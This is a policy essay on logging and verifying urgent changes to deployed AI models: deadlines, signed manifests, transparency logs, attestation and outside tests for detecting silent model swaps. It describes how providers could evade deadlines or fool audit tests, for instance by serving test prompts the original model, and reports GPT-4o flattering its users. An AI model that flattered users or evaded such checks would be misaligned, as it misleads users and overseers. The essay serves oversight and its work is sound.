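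Suppose two participants on a trial's highest dose developed dangerous heart rhythms on a Friday morning, and the investigator stopped the dose at once. Under the earlier limits, the sponsor would have phoned by Saturday morning and written by Monday, perhaps before a heart specialist had looked at the recordings. The written limit for trials of medicines became seven calendar days on 28 April 2026, according to the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England. The sponsor would now have until the following Friday to write, but would still have to contact the medicines regulator, the MHRA, within 24 hours.

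Officials from both bodies explain the change in *Safety in Clinical Trials*, an article by Budwal-Jagait, Lee and colleagues. They write that the sponsor has already acted to protect participants by the time the notice arrives, and that the extra days let it gather data that will help the regulator assess the measures. Seven days also matches the limit in European legislation.

Only some of these reasons apply to AI. A software repair can introduce a new fault, as one of Anthropic's did in August 2025, and may reach millions of users within hours, so it is less safe to assume that the danger has passed. Matching other countries is not yet a reason, since neither the American state laws nor the EU code sets a deadline for logging urgent changes. The need for data applies fully, because AI companies often repair a fault before they understand it.

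The British rule also prevents urgent measures from becoming permanent by default. If a measure requires changes to the trial's documents, the sponsor must submit them through the ordinary procedure as soon as possible, with a copy of the urgent notice attached.

American surveillance law has moved in the same direction. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can authorise emergency electronic surveillance without waiting for a court order, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order afterwards. Congress extended the deadline for applying from 24 hours to 72 in 2001, and to seven days in 2008. In the application, the Attorney General has to show that the target meets the legal test, which takes far longer than telling a judge that surveillance has begun.

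The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sets a much shorter limit. Under 17 CFR 40.6, an exchange can normally introduce a new rule by filing it at least ten business days before it takes effect. The exchange doesn't need the commission's consent, although the commission can suspend some rules for review. In an emergency, such as a sudden price squeeze, the exchange must file beforehand if practicable and otherwise within 24 hours of putting the rule into effect. This closely resembles the structure of a disclose-before-effect rule for AI, with ordinary notice, an urgent exception and a late filing. Twenty-four hours is realistic because the main thing the exchange must file is the rule itself, which it has already written.

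The time limits seem to reflect what each filing contains. Nuclear operators have an hour to report an emergency departure from their technical specifications, which they can do by phone. An exchange has a day to file a text that already exists. Sponsors and government lawyers have a week to assemble evidence, and in both cases someone in authority has already heard the basic facts.

None of these regimes now uses 72 hours as its general limit for a change, though a three-day limit still applies to some British research. Sponsors of trials approved before 28 April 2026 can ask to remain temporarily under the old safety-reporting rules. The Clinical Trials Toolkit also gives three days for research that doesn't test a medicine, and the Health Research Authority announced its extension only for trials of medicines. The federal process safety standard that applies to American chemical plants,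 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures for managing changes but sets no number of hours for documenting an emergency one. A plant's owner might choose 72 hours as company practice. Anyone drafting a 72-hour rule for AI will have to justify the figure on its merits.

### When the clock starts

A deadline means little unless the rule says when it starts. Suppose a chatbot has been revealing customers' home addresses. A manager approves a filter at 14.00 on a Thursday, and the first user gets it at 16.00. The company's compliance team hears about it at 10.00 on Friday. At 15.00 the following Wednesday, a committee decides that the filter was an urgent change under the rule.

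| Clock starts at | 72 hours end | How a provider could stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Sunday 14.00 | Agree by phone and sign the approval later |
| Time of effect | Sunday 16.00 | Call the first stages of the rollout a test |
| Awareness | Monday 10.00 | Keep the news from the staff whose knowledge counts |
| Formal determination | Saturday 15.00, nine days after the change | Postpone the committee's meeting |

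Starting the clock at awareness makes sense for incidents, since a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. Under CIRCIA, the clock starts at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, before investigators have confirmed what happened, according to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*. The article also warns that companies can lose hours deciding who has the authority to declare that belief. A provider that deliberately edits its own system has no such uncertainty, and starting the clock at awareness would needlessly create some.

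A formal determination is the easiest starting point for a reporting deadline to delay. American listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, so the Securities and Exchange Commission also requires them to make that determination without unreasonable delay. New York's AI law has a similar flaw. It requires a report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief. A developer that had the facts on Monday and made its determination ten days later could argue that it may choose the later deadline. The legislature probably meant the earlier one, and Illinois avoids the argument by mentioning only reasonable belief.

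The time of authorisation is harder to manipulate if the software refuses a change until someone approves it. Starting the 72 hours at authorisation works for surveillance, where action usually follows soon after approval. But if a manager approves a filter on Monday in case an attack spreads, and engineers don't switch it on until Friday, the 72 hours run out before anything has changed.

The seventy-two hours are best counted from the time the change takes effect, because the release software can record that time to the second and the rest of the rule uses the same definition. Later stages of a rollout or later patches in a series shouldn't restart the deadline. For example, a provider fighting an attack might edit a filter eleven times in one night. It could reasonably describe all eleven edits in one entry, but the deadline should run from the first edit.

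Two kinds of change still need a deadline based on what the provider knows. A provider may not know about an edit that an employee made without permission, as at xAI in May 2025, or may wrongly believe that a change can't affect behaviour, as with Anthropic's load balancing. In these cases, the seventy-two hours should start when anyone working for the provider has facts that would support a reasonable belief that the change happened and needed disclosure. The log should still say when the change actually took effect, so that readers can see how long it went unrecorded.

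### Hours, days and weekends

If a provider releases an urgent patch at 18.00 on a Friday, 72 hours end at 18.00 on Monday, while three business days end on Wednesday. Public holidays widen the gap. If a British provider patches its system at 18.00 on Thursday 24 December 2026, 72 hours end on Sunday 27 December, but three business days end on Thursday 31 December, because Friday is Christmas Day and the following Monday is also a holiday.

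A rule can sensibly measure advance notice in business days and the deadline for an after-the-fact log in hours. People who receive advance notice need working time to test the new version. The log takes only the provider's time, and a provider that can release a patch on a holiday has someone at work who can write five sentences about it. A deadline in hours is therefore fair for a short entry, but much less fair for an analysis that needs a statistician, a lawyer and the engineer who wrote the faulty code, who may all be away until Monday.

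Britain's seven calendar days are a good compromise for the longer document. Any seven-day period contains exactly one weekend, so it doesn't matter which day an emergency happens, and nobody has to look up which country's holidays apply.

### The GPT-4o repair against a 72-hour limit

OpenAI had no duty to log its repair of GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update made the model flatter its users, but it published enough dates to work out when a 72-hour deadline would have fallen. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, so a log entry would have been due by late on Wednesday 30 April. It began a second change, the rollback to the earlier weights, on Monday, so that entry would have been due on Thursday 1 May.

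The exception might well have covered both. OpenAI wrote that the updated model's answers could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if the update had pushed one in a million of them into something dangerous, 500 people would have been affected.

OpenAI published its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on about 29 April, well within both limits. In it, OpenAI announced the rollback, admitted that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", and blamed this on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It also listed planned fixes, including better system prompts and more user testing before release.

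As a log entry, though, the post would have failed. It didn't mention that OpenAI had already changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which would have started the seventy-two-hour period. It also left out the times, the old and new prompt text, and the name of the person who approved the edit. A customer who noticed on Monday morning that ChatGPT had become less warm would not have learned from the post that two separate changes might be responsible.

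OpenAI published the full account on Friday 2 May, more than four days after the prompt edit and a day after the later of the two limits. The account included the date of the edit, the likely causes and the testers' doubts, but still omitted the prompt text. OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an "early assessment". A seven-day limit would have given OpenAI until Sunday 4 May.

A single 72-hour deadline would have served readers badly here. OpenAI would have had to guess at the causes or miss the deadline if a full explanation was required, and might never have had to explain them if a short notice was enough. On Sunday night, OpenAI already had the facts missing from the first post. Its engineers knew which text they had changed, when, and on whose authority, and could have recorded this without an investigation.

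### A log in two stages

The log should therefore have two deadlines. The provider files a short first entry within 24 hours of the change taking effect, and a second entry with causes and test results within seven calendar days. If existing law already sets a 72-hour deadline, a drafter can apply it to the first entry, since the GPT-4o dates suggest that a large company could easily meet it. The drafter shouldn't require a proven cause by then.

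Twenty-four hours is shorter than most incident deadlines, and an engineer in the middle of an attack may resent it. CISA received many comments asking it to reduce the burden of its reports and define its terms more clearly. But the release software can fill in much of the first entry automatically, and the rest takes a few minutes. Prompt logging lets the regulator warn other providers that may have the same flaw, so they can protect themselves, and customers whose applications break can find out why the next day. Evidence also disappears quickly. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten them by the time they learn of the incident.

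Early entries also make honest review easier, because a manager who records the hazard on the night of the change does so before knowing whether the repair will work or whether journalists will take an interest. After a week, the manager knows both and may remember the danger as more obvious than it was.

| Subject | First entry, within 24 hours | Second entry, within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Change | System, part changed, exact old and new versions | Side effects and later adjustments |
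| Timing | Time of effect and share of users reached | When the hazard began and when staff first knew of it |
| Hazard | Harm that seemed likely, and how soon | Harm that occurred and how many people it affected |
| Alternatives | Why no step that complied with the rule was adequate | Evidence for that judgment |
| Cause | Suspected cause, or "unknown" | Cause and evidence, or progress so far |
| Tests | Any tests before release, even if there were none | The same tests on the old and new versions, with every run |
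| Responsibility | Who authorised the change, and when | Whether the provider could have acted earlier |
| Next step | Date the permission expires | Withdrawal, or the date of ordinary notice |

The first entry for a filter against ransomware might read: "At 17.25 on Friday 15 January 2027 we began blocking a phrase that makes the assistant write working ransomware. About 500 requests an hour were succeeding. The filter reached all users by 17.40. Thousands of people were using the phrase, so suspending accounts would have been too slow. The head of security approved the filter at 17.20. We don't yet know why the phrase works, and we have not tested the filter on ordinary programming requests." The regulator would also get the phrase, which the public entry should leave out for now.

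By the following Friday, the company might have found that the filter also blocks 3% of legitimate requests about encrypting files. The second entry should include this finding, the tests that revealed it, and a plan to narrow the filter. In the meantime, a customer whose backup software stops working on Saturday can guess the reason from the first entry, where the company admitted that nobody had tested ordinary requests.

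Seven days will sometimes be too short to find a problem's cause. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, so an honest second entry after seven days would have said that they were still looking. For incidents, the EU code calls for updates every four weeks until the company resolves the problem and a final report within 60 days after that. The same intervals could work for a change log. But the rule shouldn't let the provider delay the whole second entry, since the test results and the number of people affected may be ready long before the cause is known.

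If a first entry is wrong, the provider should file a correction and leave the original visible. The American AI laws make amendments to incident reports optional, but corrections to a change log should be mandatory whenever the mistake could affect whether a reader thinks the exception applied.

### Late logs and rejected justifications

An urgent fix should stay in place even if the provider logs it late. Switching off a ransomware filter because of late paperwork, for example, would leave more people exposed to attacks. The provider should have to explain the delay, as the GDPR requires for late breach notices, and pay a penalty that grows with the delay.

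A daily penalty can easily be too small, as New York's law shows. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state's new AI office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its owners and contacts. A developer that must file this statement has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a month's delay would cost it about $30,000, less than an hour's revenue. A better penalty for late logs might depend on revenue. Missing the first deadline could also end the urgent permission early, so that the provider must begin the ordinary notice period at once.

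The penalty for filing late must be much lower than the penalty for not filing. Otherwise an employee who notices on Tuesday that Saturday's change was never logged has a reason to keep quiet. An entry that the provider files on its own initiative, even weeks late, should count in its favour, but one filed only after a customer complains or a regulator asks should count as a concealed change.

Rejecting a justification is more complicated, because the change is already in use. The surveillance law is a useful guide here because the government gains little from the exception when the emergency was not real. If a judge refuses the application, the emergency surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence.

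An AI rule can remove the benefit in the same way. If a company used the exception to launch a feature in time for a conference, it should withdraw the feature, give ordinary notice and wait the full period, with no credit for the days the feature was live. The company would still have benefited from launching in time for the conference, so a fine has to cover that advantage as well. A sudden withdrawal would hurt customers who had started to rely on the feature, so the regulator could allow them a few days to switch.

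Unlike other changes, a safeguard should stay in place even if a reviewer finds that it wasn't urgent. For example, a filter against dangerous medical advice may be a good idea, but if the provider had known about the problem for a month, it could have given notice. Removing the filter would expose patients to the advice again, so the provider should keep it running during the ordinary notice period, and any penalty should reflect the missing notice. If the reviewer finds that the filter was urgent but broader than necessary, the provider should narrow it. If the same release included an unrelated change, such as a lower default reasoning effort, the provider should have to reverse only that change.

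If the provider removes or narrows a rejected change, that is another modification with its own effective time, so it needs its own log entry. The regulator should set a date for the reversal. The provider should test the resulting system, because without the rejected change it may not match any version the provider has previously disclosed.

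## Making the record hard to bypass and checking it from outside

A rule that staff must log a change before releasing it works only if they obey it. xAI had a review procedure for prompt changes in May 2025, but someone edited Grok's prompt without following it. A provider can instead build the log into the system that runs the model, so that a server won't load a prompt, filter or set of weights that has no log entry. AI agents now make changes to deployed systems too, so the log has to be outside the control of any person or agent making a change.

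### From a prompt edit to a running server

Suppose the company with the tenants' chatbot wants to release the prompt that stops quoting legal limits on deposits. In an enforced system, the release has four steps:

1. The release software calculates a hash of each part of the system, including the weights, prompt, filter settings and routing rules, much as Anthropic does for the entries in its ledger of software flaws. With the common SHA-256 method, a hash has 64 characters whether the file is one line or hundreds of gigabytes. The software lists the hashes in a short file called a manifest.
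2. The manager who authorises the change signs the manifest with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
3. The software sends the signed manifest to an append-only log run by another organisation, which returns a receipt.
4. Before loading the new prompt, each server hashes it and looks for a logged manifest with the same hash. If there is none, the server keeps running the old prompt.

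*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a system in which a manifest must have a valid signature and pass a policy check before anything runs. The software adds each accepted manifest to a log. *Atlas* (2025) proposes logging changes to a model's weights and settings earlier, during training.

The fourth step is the weakest because the provider owns the servers, and an administrator could remove the check. Trusted hardware makes this harder. Some chips have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with its own key, a process called attestation. A user's device can request the signed measurement and send data only if the server's software is in the log. The provider could still run unlogged software, but those devices wouldn't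 use it.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this protection slowed a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the server produced about 3% less text per second, and users waited 79 milliseconds for the first word instead of 68. The slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

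Attestation can also cover individual answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that signs a statement tying each output to the weights and system prompt that produced it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for public funding, which would let an outsider confirm that an agency had loaded the approved model, scoring rules and prompt. If every answer came with a signed statement like this, a customer could prove which version produced a disputed answer.

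A simpler step is already in use at Replicate, which hosts other developers' models. Abraham and Bucknall found that the company identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can return to the same version later. None of the other 15 companies they examined offered an equivalent.

### How the log resists rewriting

The idea of a public append-only log comes from website security. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a certificate, a signed file confirming that the site belongs to the bank. The companies that issue certificates sometimes make mistakes, and a criminal who tricked an issuer could get a certificate in the bank's name without the bank finding out.

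Certificate Transparency addresses this with public logs of certificates that anyone can search. Most browsers trust only certificates that the issuer has submitted to the logs, according to *CT (Certificate Transparency)*, so issuers have little choice but to take part. A website's owner can subscribe to a monitor, a service that sends an alert when a new certificate in the owner's name appears in the logs. Monitors for AI logs could alert a hospital whenever a provider logs a new version of a system the hospital uses.

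The logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, which Laurie (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, sets out as an experimental internet standard. Take a log with four entries, whose hashes are H1, H2, H3 and H4. The software joins H1 to H2 and hashes the pair, does the same with H3 and H4, and then hashes the two results together:

root = H( H(H1 + H2) + H(H3 + H4) )

Here H( ) means "the hash of" and + means joining two strings end to end. If anyone changes an entry, the root changes too. In Laurie's scheme, the software hashes entries and pairs in slightly different ways, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

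To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies H4, the hash of the fourth entry, and the hash of the first pair. An auditor hashes the third entry, combines the result with H4, combines that with the hash of the first pair, and checks that the answer matches the root. This example, from *Certificate Transparency* (2026), takes two hashes for four entries. Each further hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 hashes, at 32 bytes each, are enough for a log of 1,048,576 entries and take up 640 bytes. A log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes.

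An auditor can also use the same tree to detect changes to earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saves the root when the log has four entries, and the operator then adds two more. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the hash of the new pair. The operator supplies the hash of the new pair, and the auditor combines it with the saved root and checks the result against the new root. If the operator has since altered the second entry, the result won't match, and no known computer could find a false hash for the new pair that would make it match. Larger logs need a few more hashes, but the auditor never has to download the whole log.

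An operator could also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for everyone else. Each log would pass these checks on its own, but their roots would differ. The regulator and the public could therefore detect the deception by comparing roots, as a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, points out.

All of this depends on someone outside the provider keeping the old roots. If the provider has the only copies, it can rebuild the whole tree with a false entry and nobody will know. A rule could require the provider to send each new root to the regulator and at least one other organisation every hour.

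### Devices that accept only logged software

Apple has run an AI service of this kind since 2024. When an iPhone's own model can't handle a request, the phone can send it to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in a public append-only log can read it. Apple also left out the remote access that engineers normally use to repair live servers, and staff can't load extra software onto a running server, even during an outage. An unauthorised edit therefore couldn't reach users without a new signed and logged release.

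Apple promised to publish the software behind every log entry. In October 2024 it released tools that let researchers run this software on a Mac and check the log's consistency, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported. It also published the code that a user's device runs to check the servers, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

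In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an additional append-only record of all the Google hardware involved, and says the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer. The expansion suggests that a provider doesn't need its own chips or data centres to use this approach.

Google's Private AI Compute relied more on a private auditor when it launched in November 2025. Google wrote that an external auditor had validated the design and that the company planned to allow deeper independent checks later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), examined the service's transparency log among other parts. It concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).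 That exception matters a great deal for a disclosure rule, because most of the changes such a rule covers are ones the provider has decided to make.

These services protect privacy, but a disclosure rule would require them to do more. For instance, Apple's load balancers sit outside the protected part of its system. During Anthropic's 2025 misrouting fault, a log of server software could have listed every configuration correctly without showing that some requests were going to the wrong one. The provider would also have to log its routing rules, or label each answer with the hash of the version that produced it.

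Apple can make the phone check the attestation because it controls the phone's software. But many people use chatbots through a web page, which the provider supplies and could change to skip the check. Business customers can instead have their own programs check the attestation and reject a server that fails.

### What a log doesn't reveal

A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe its contents. If one prompt edit corrects a spelling mistake and another tells a medical chatbot to recommend fatal doses, the two new hashes will look equally random. The log can prove that the provider recorded the second edit before making it, but not that the edit was safe. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise points out that knowing exactly which model weights are running doesn't establish that anyone should trust them.

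Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that a log can't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. A log does stop an operator from hiding a malicious version after deploying it. A hash is useful to most people only when the provider attaches something readable, such as an audit or a plain description of the change.

The manifest should therefore include hashes of the notice and the test results as well as the software. If a provider's notice described a new filter as harmless and the filter turned out to block half of all medical questions, the provider couldn't later replace it with a more careful notice. Investigators would have the exact text of the original, even if it was false.

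### An urgent path without a gap in the record

A system that blocks unlogged changes could also block an emergency repair if the log were slow or down. Certificate Transparency had a similar problem. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, explains that if a log published one new root a day, a website would have to wait hours for proof that its certificate was in the tree.

The solution was a signed timestamp, which the log returns immediately as a promise to add the entry. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand proof that the entry is there. If the log can't supply that proof, Laurie treats this as evidence that the log has failed. An AI provider's servers could accept the timestamp in the same way, so an urgent change would have to wait only for the log's reply.

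For a filter against ransomware, the release software would hash the filter, get a timestamp and then switch the filter on. The public could see immediately that the provider had made an urgent change at 17.25, but not which phrase the filter blocked. The written entries would follow by their own deadlines. Once the provider published the details, anyone could check them against the hash. Apple similarly has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software itself.

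A hash alone may not keep a short phrase secret, because an attacker could hash millions of likely phrases until one matched the entry. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the phrase before hashing it, and publishing the string with the phrase later.

The provider should also be able to use a second log, run by a different organisation, in case the first one fails. The provider can log some emergency versions in advance, such as a stricter filter or a mode that answers nothing, so that servers accept them even if both logs are down. It shouldn't keep a master key that bypasses the log, because a dishonest employee could use it too.

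### Testing for changes from outside

Most AI services have no public log of this kind. Even where one exists, outsiders need a way to detect unlogged changes. They can send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the answers, but one different answer is weak evidence of a change, because models vary their wording even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version of a model the same questions again in their 2023 study, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

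Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. An auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the service. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same word or part of a word. It then calculates

difference = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

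Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sets also match at 12, the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, which shows no sign of a change. If they match at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference of at least 6, the auditor concludes that the two models differ.

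In simulations, this test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

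The auditor can look for changes over time by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This works for closed models too, but it can't show whether the service was running the advertised model to begin with.

Repeating a large test every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues instead tracked the probabilities a model assigns to the first word of its response. Hourly checks with this method cost about $0.14 a year per model. But only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace reported these probabilities.

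A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. The auditor searches for prompts where two first words have almost exactly the same probability. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the weights can make it give only one of them. The auditor then needs only three answers to each of five such prompts.

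Researchers tracked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. In a wider search of 131 services, the method found suitable prompts for 78%.

Some providers may send only part of their traffic to another model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for this by asking the service for random numbers, which different models produce in different patterns. Their test can also estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute model, to within about four percentage points, if it has already sampled that model. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead runs a trusted copy of the model and counts answers that the copy would have been very unlikely to write, so it works only for models with published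 weights.

The table compares the five tests, but their detection rates come from different experiments and can't be used to rank them. A score in the table is the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Sample | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers from each side | 77.4% median | 5%, set by the auditor | Under $1 per audit |
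| Chauvin and colleagues, word probabilities | One word per request | Score of 91.5% | Depend on the chosen threshold | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues, undecided prompts | 15 one-word answers | Score of 90% | Depend on the chosen threshold | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Set by a trial run | 85% on average with 30% of traffic rerouted, for models the test can tell apart | 1.7% | Varies |
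| *API-TAIL* | 200 answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases with 10% rerouted | At most 6.9% | Under $0.16, plus computing |

### Changes that escape the tests

Small rollouts are hard to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test detected the change about as often as it would have raised a false alarm. *API-TAIL* does better, but with 5% of traffic rerouted to a substitute model, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the substitute. Outside tests will therefore usually detect a staged rollout too late to prove exactly when it took effect.

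Closely related models can also go undetected. In one *API-TAIL* experiment, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. When 10% of traffic was rerouted to it, the test never detected the switch, even with 400 answers. Text comparisons can similarly miss compressed versions. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

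A random sample of prompts will usually miss a filter as narrow as Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. The limits were expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor who sent 200 ordinary prompts would have had about a 6% chance of triggering them even once. To have a good chance of finding them, the auditor would have needed to suspect such a filter and write prompts about building language models. Testing with single questions would also miss a fault like the Claude Code caching bug, which appeared only in resumed sessions.

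More specialised tests cover some of these gaps. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a statistical test to check whether a service's hidden system prompt still matches a known one. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in set situations. Longer tests can find changes that matter more to users. In 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

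Some tests ignore certain changes on purpose. *API-TAIL* treats differences in default settings and system prompts as legitimate, because honest companies run the same model in different ways. When its developers adjusted two older tests to allow for this, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried. Zhang and colleagues leave out changes in reasoning effort, because a provider that charges by the amount of text makes no extra profit from them. But a disclosure rule covers changes to prompts, settings and reasoning effort, so a regulator can't assume a service has stayed the same because it passes one of these tests.

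A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model. Auditors can make this harder by changing their prompts often and making them look like ordinary requests. Tests that depend on a few special prompts, such as those for which a model's most likely outputs are almost equally probable, are easier to recognise.

Frequent testing produces false alarms too. A test with a 1% false alarm rate, run every hour for a year, would raise about 88 false alarms for each service. In their daily tracking, Chauvin and colleagues counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days. This rule removes many false alarms, but it delays real ones and would miss a bad update that the provider reversed in three days.

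When a test detects a shift, someone still has to find out what happened. After detecting suspected changes in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. A rule could require a provider to answer such a question within, say, five business days by pointing to the log entry or confirming that there is none. A missing entry would give the regulator a reason to inspect the provider's servers.

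Testers may also need legal protection. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model providers they examined had terms that prohibited benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause about competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose protecting good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance, possibly on condition that the testers publish their methods and notify the provider.
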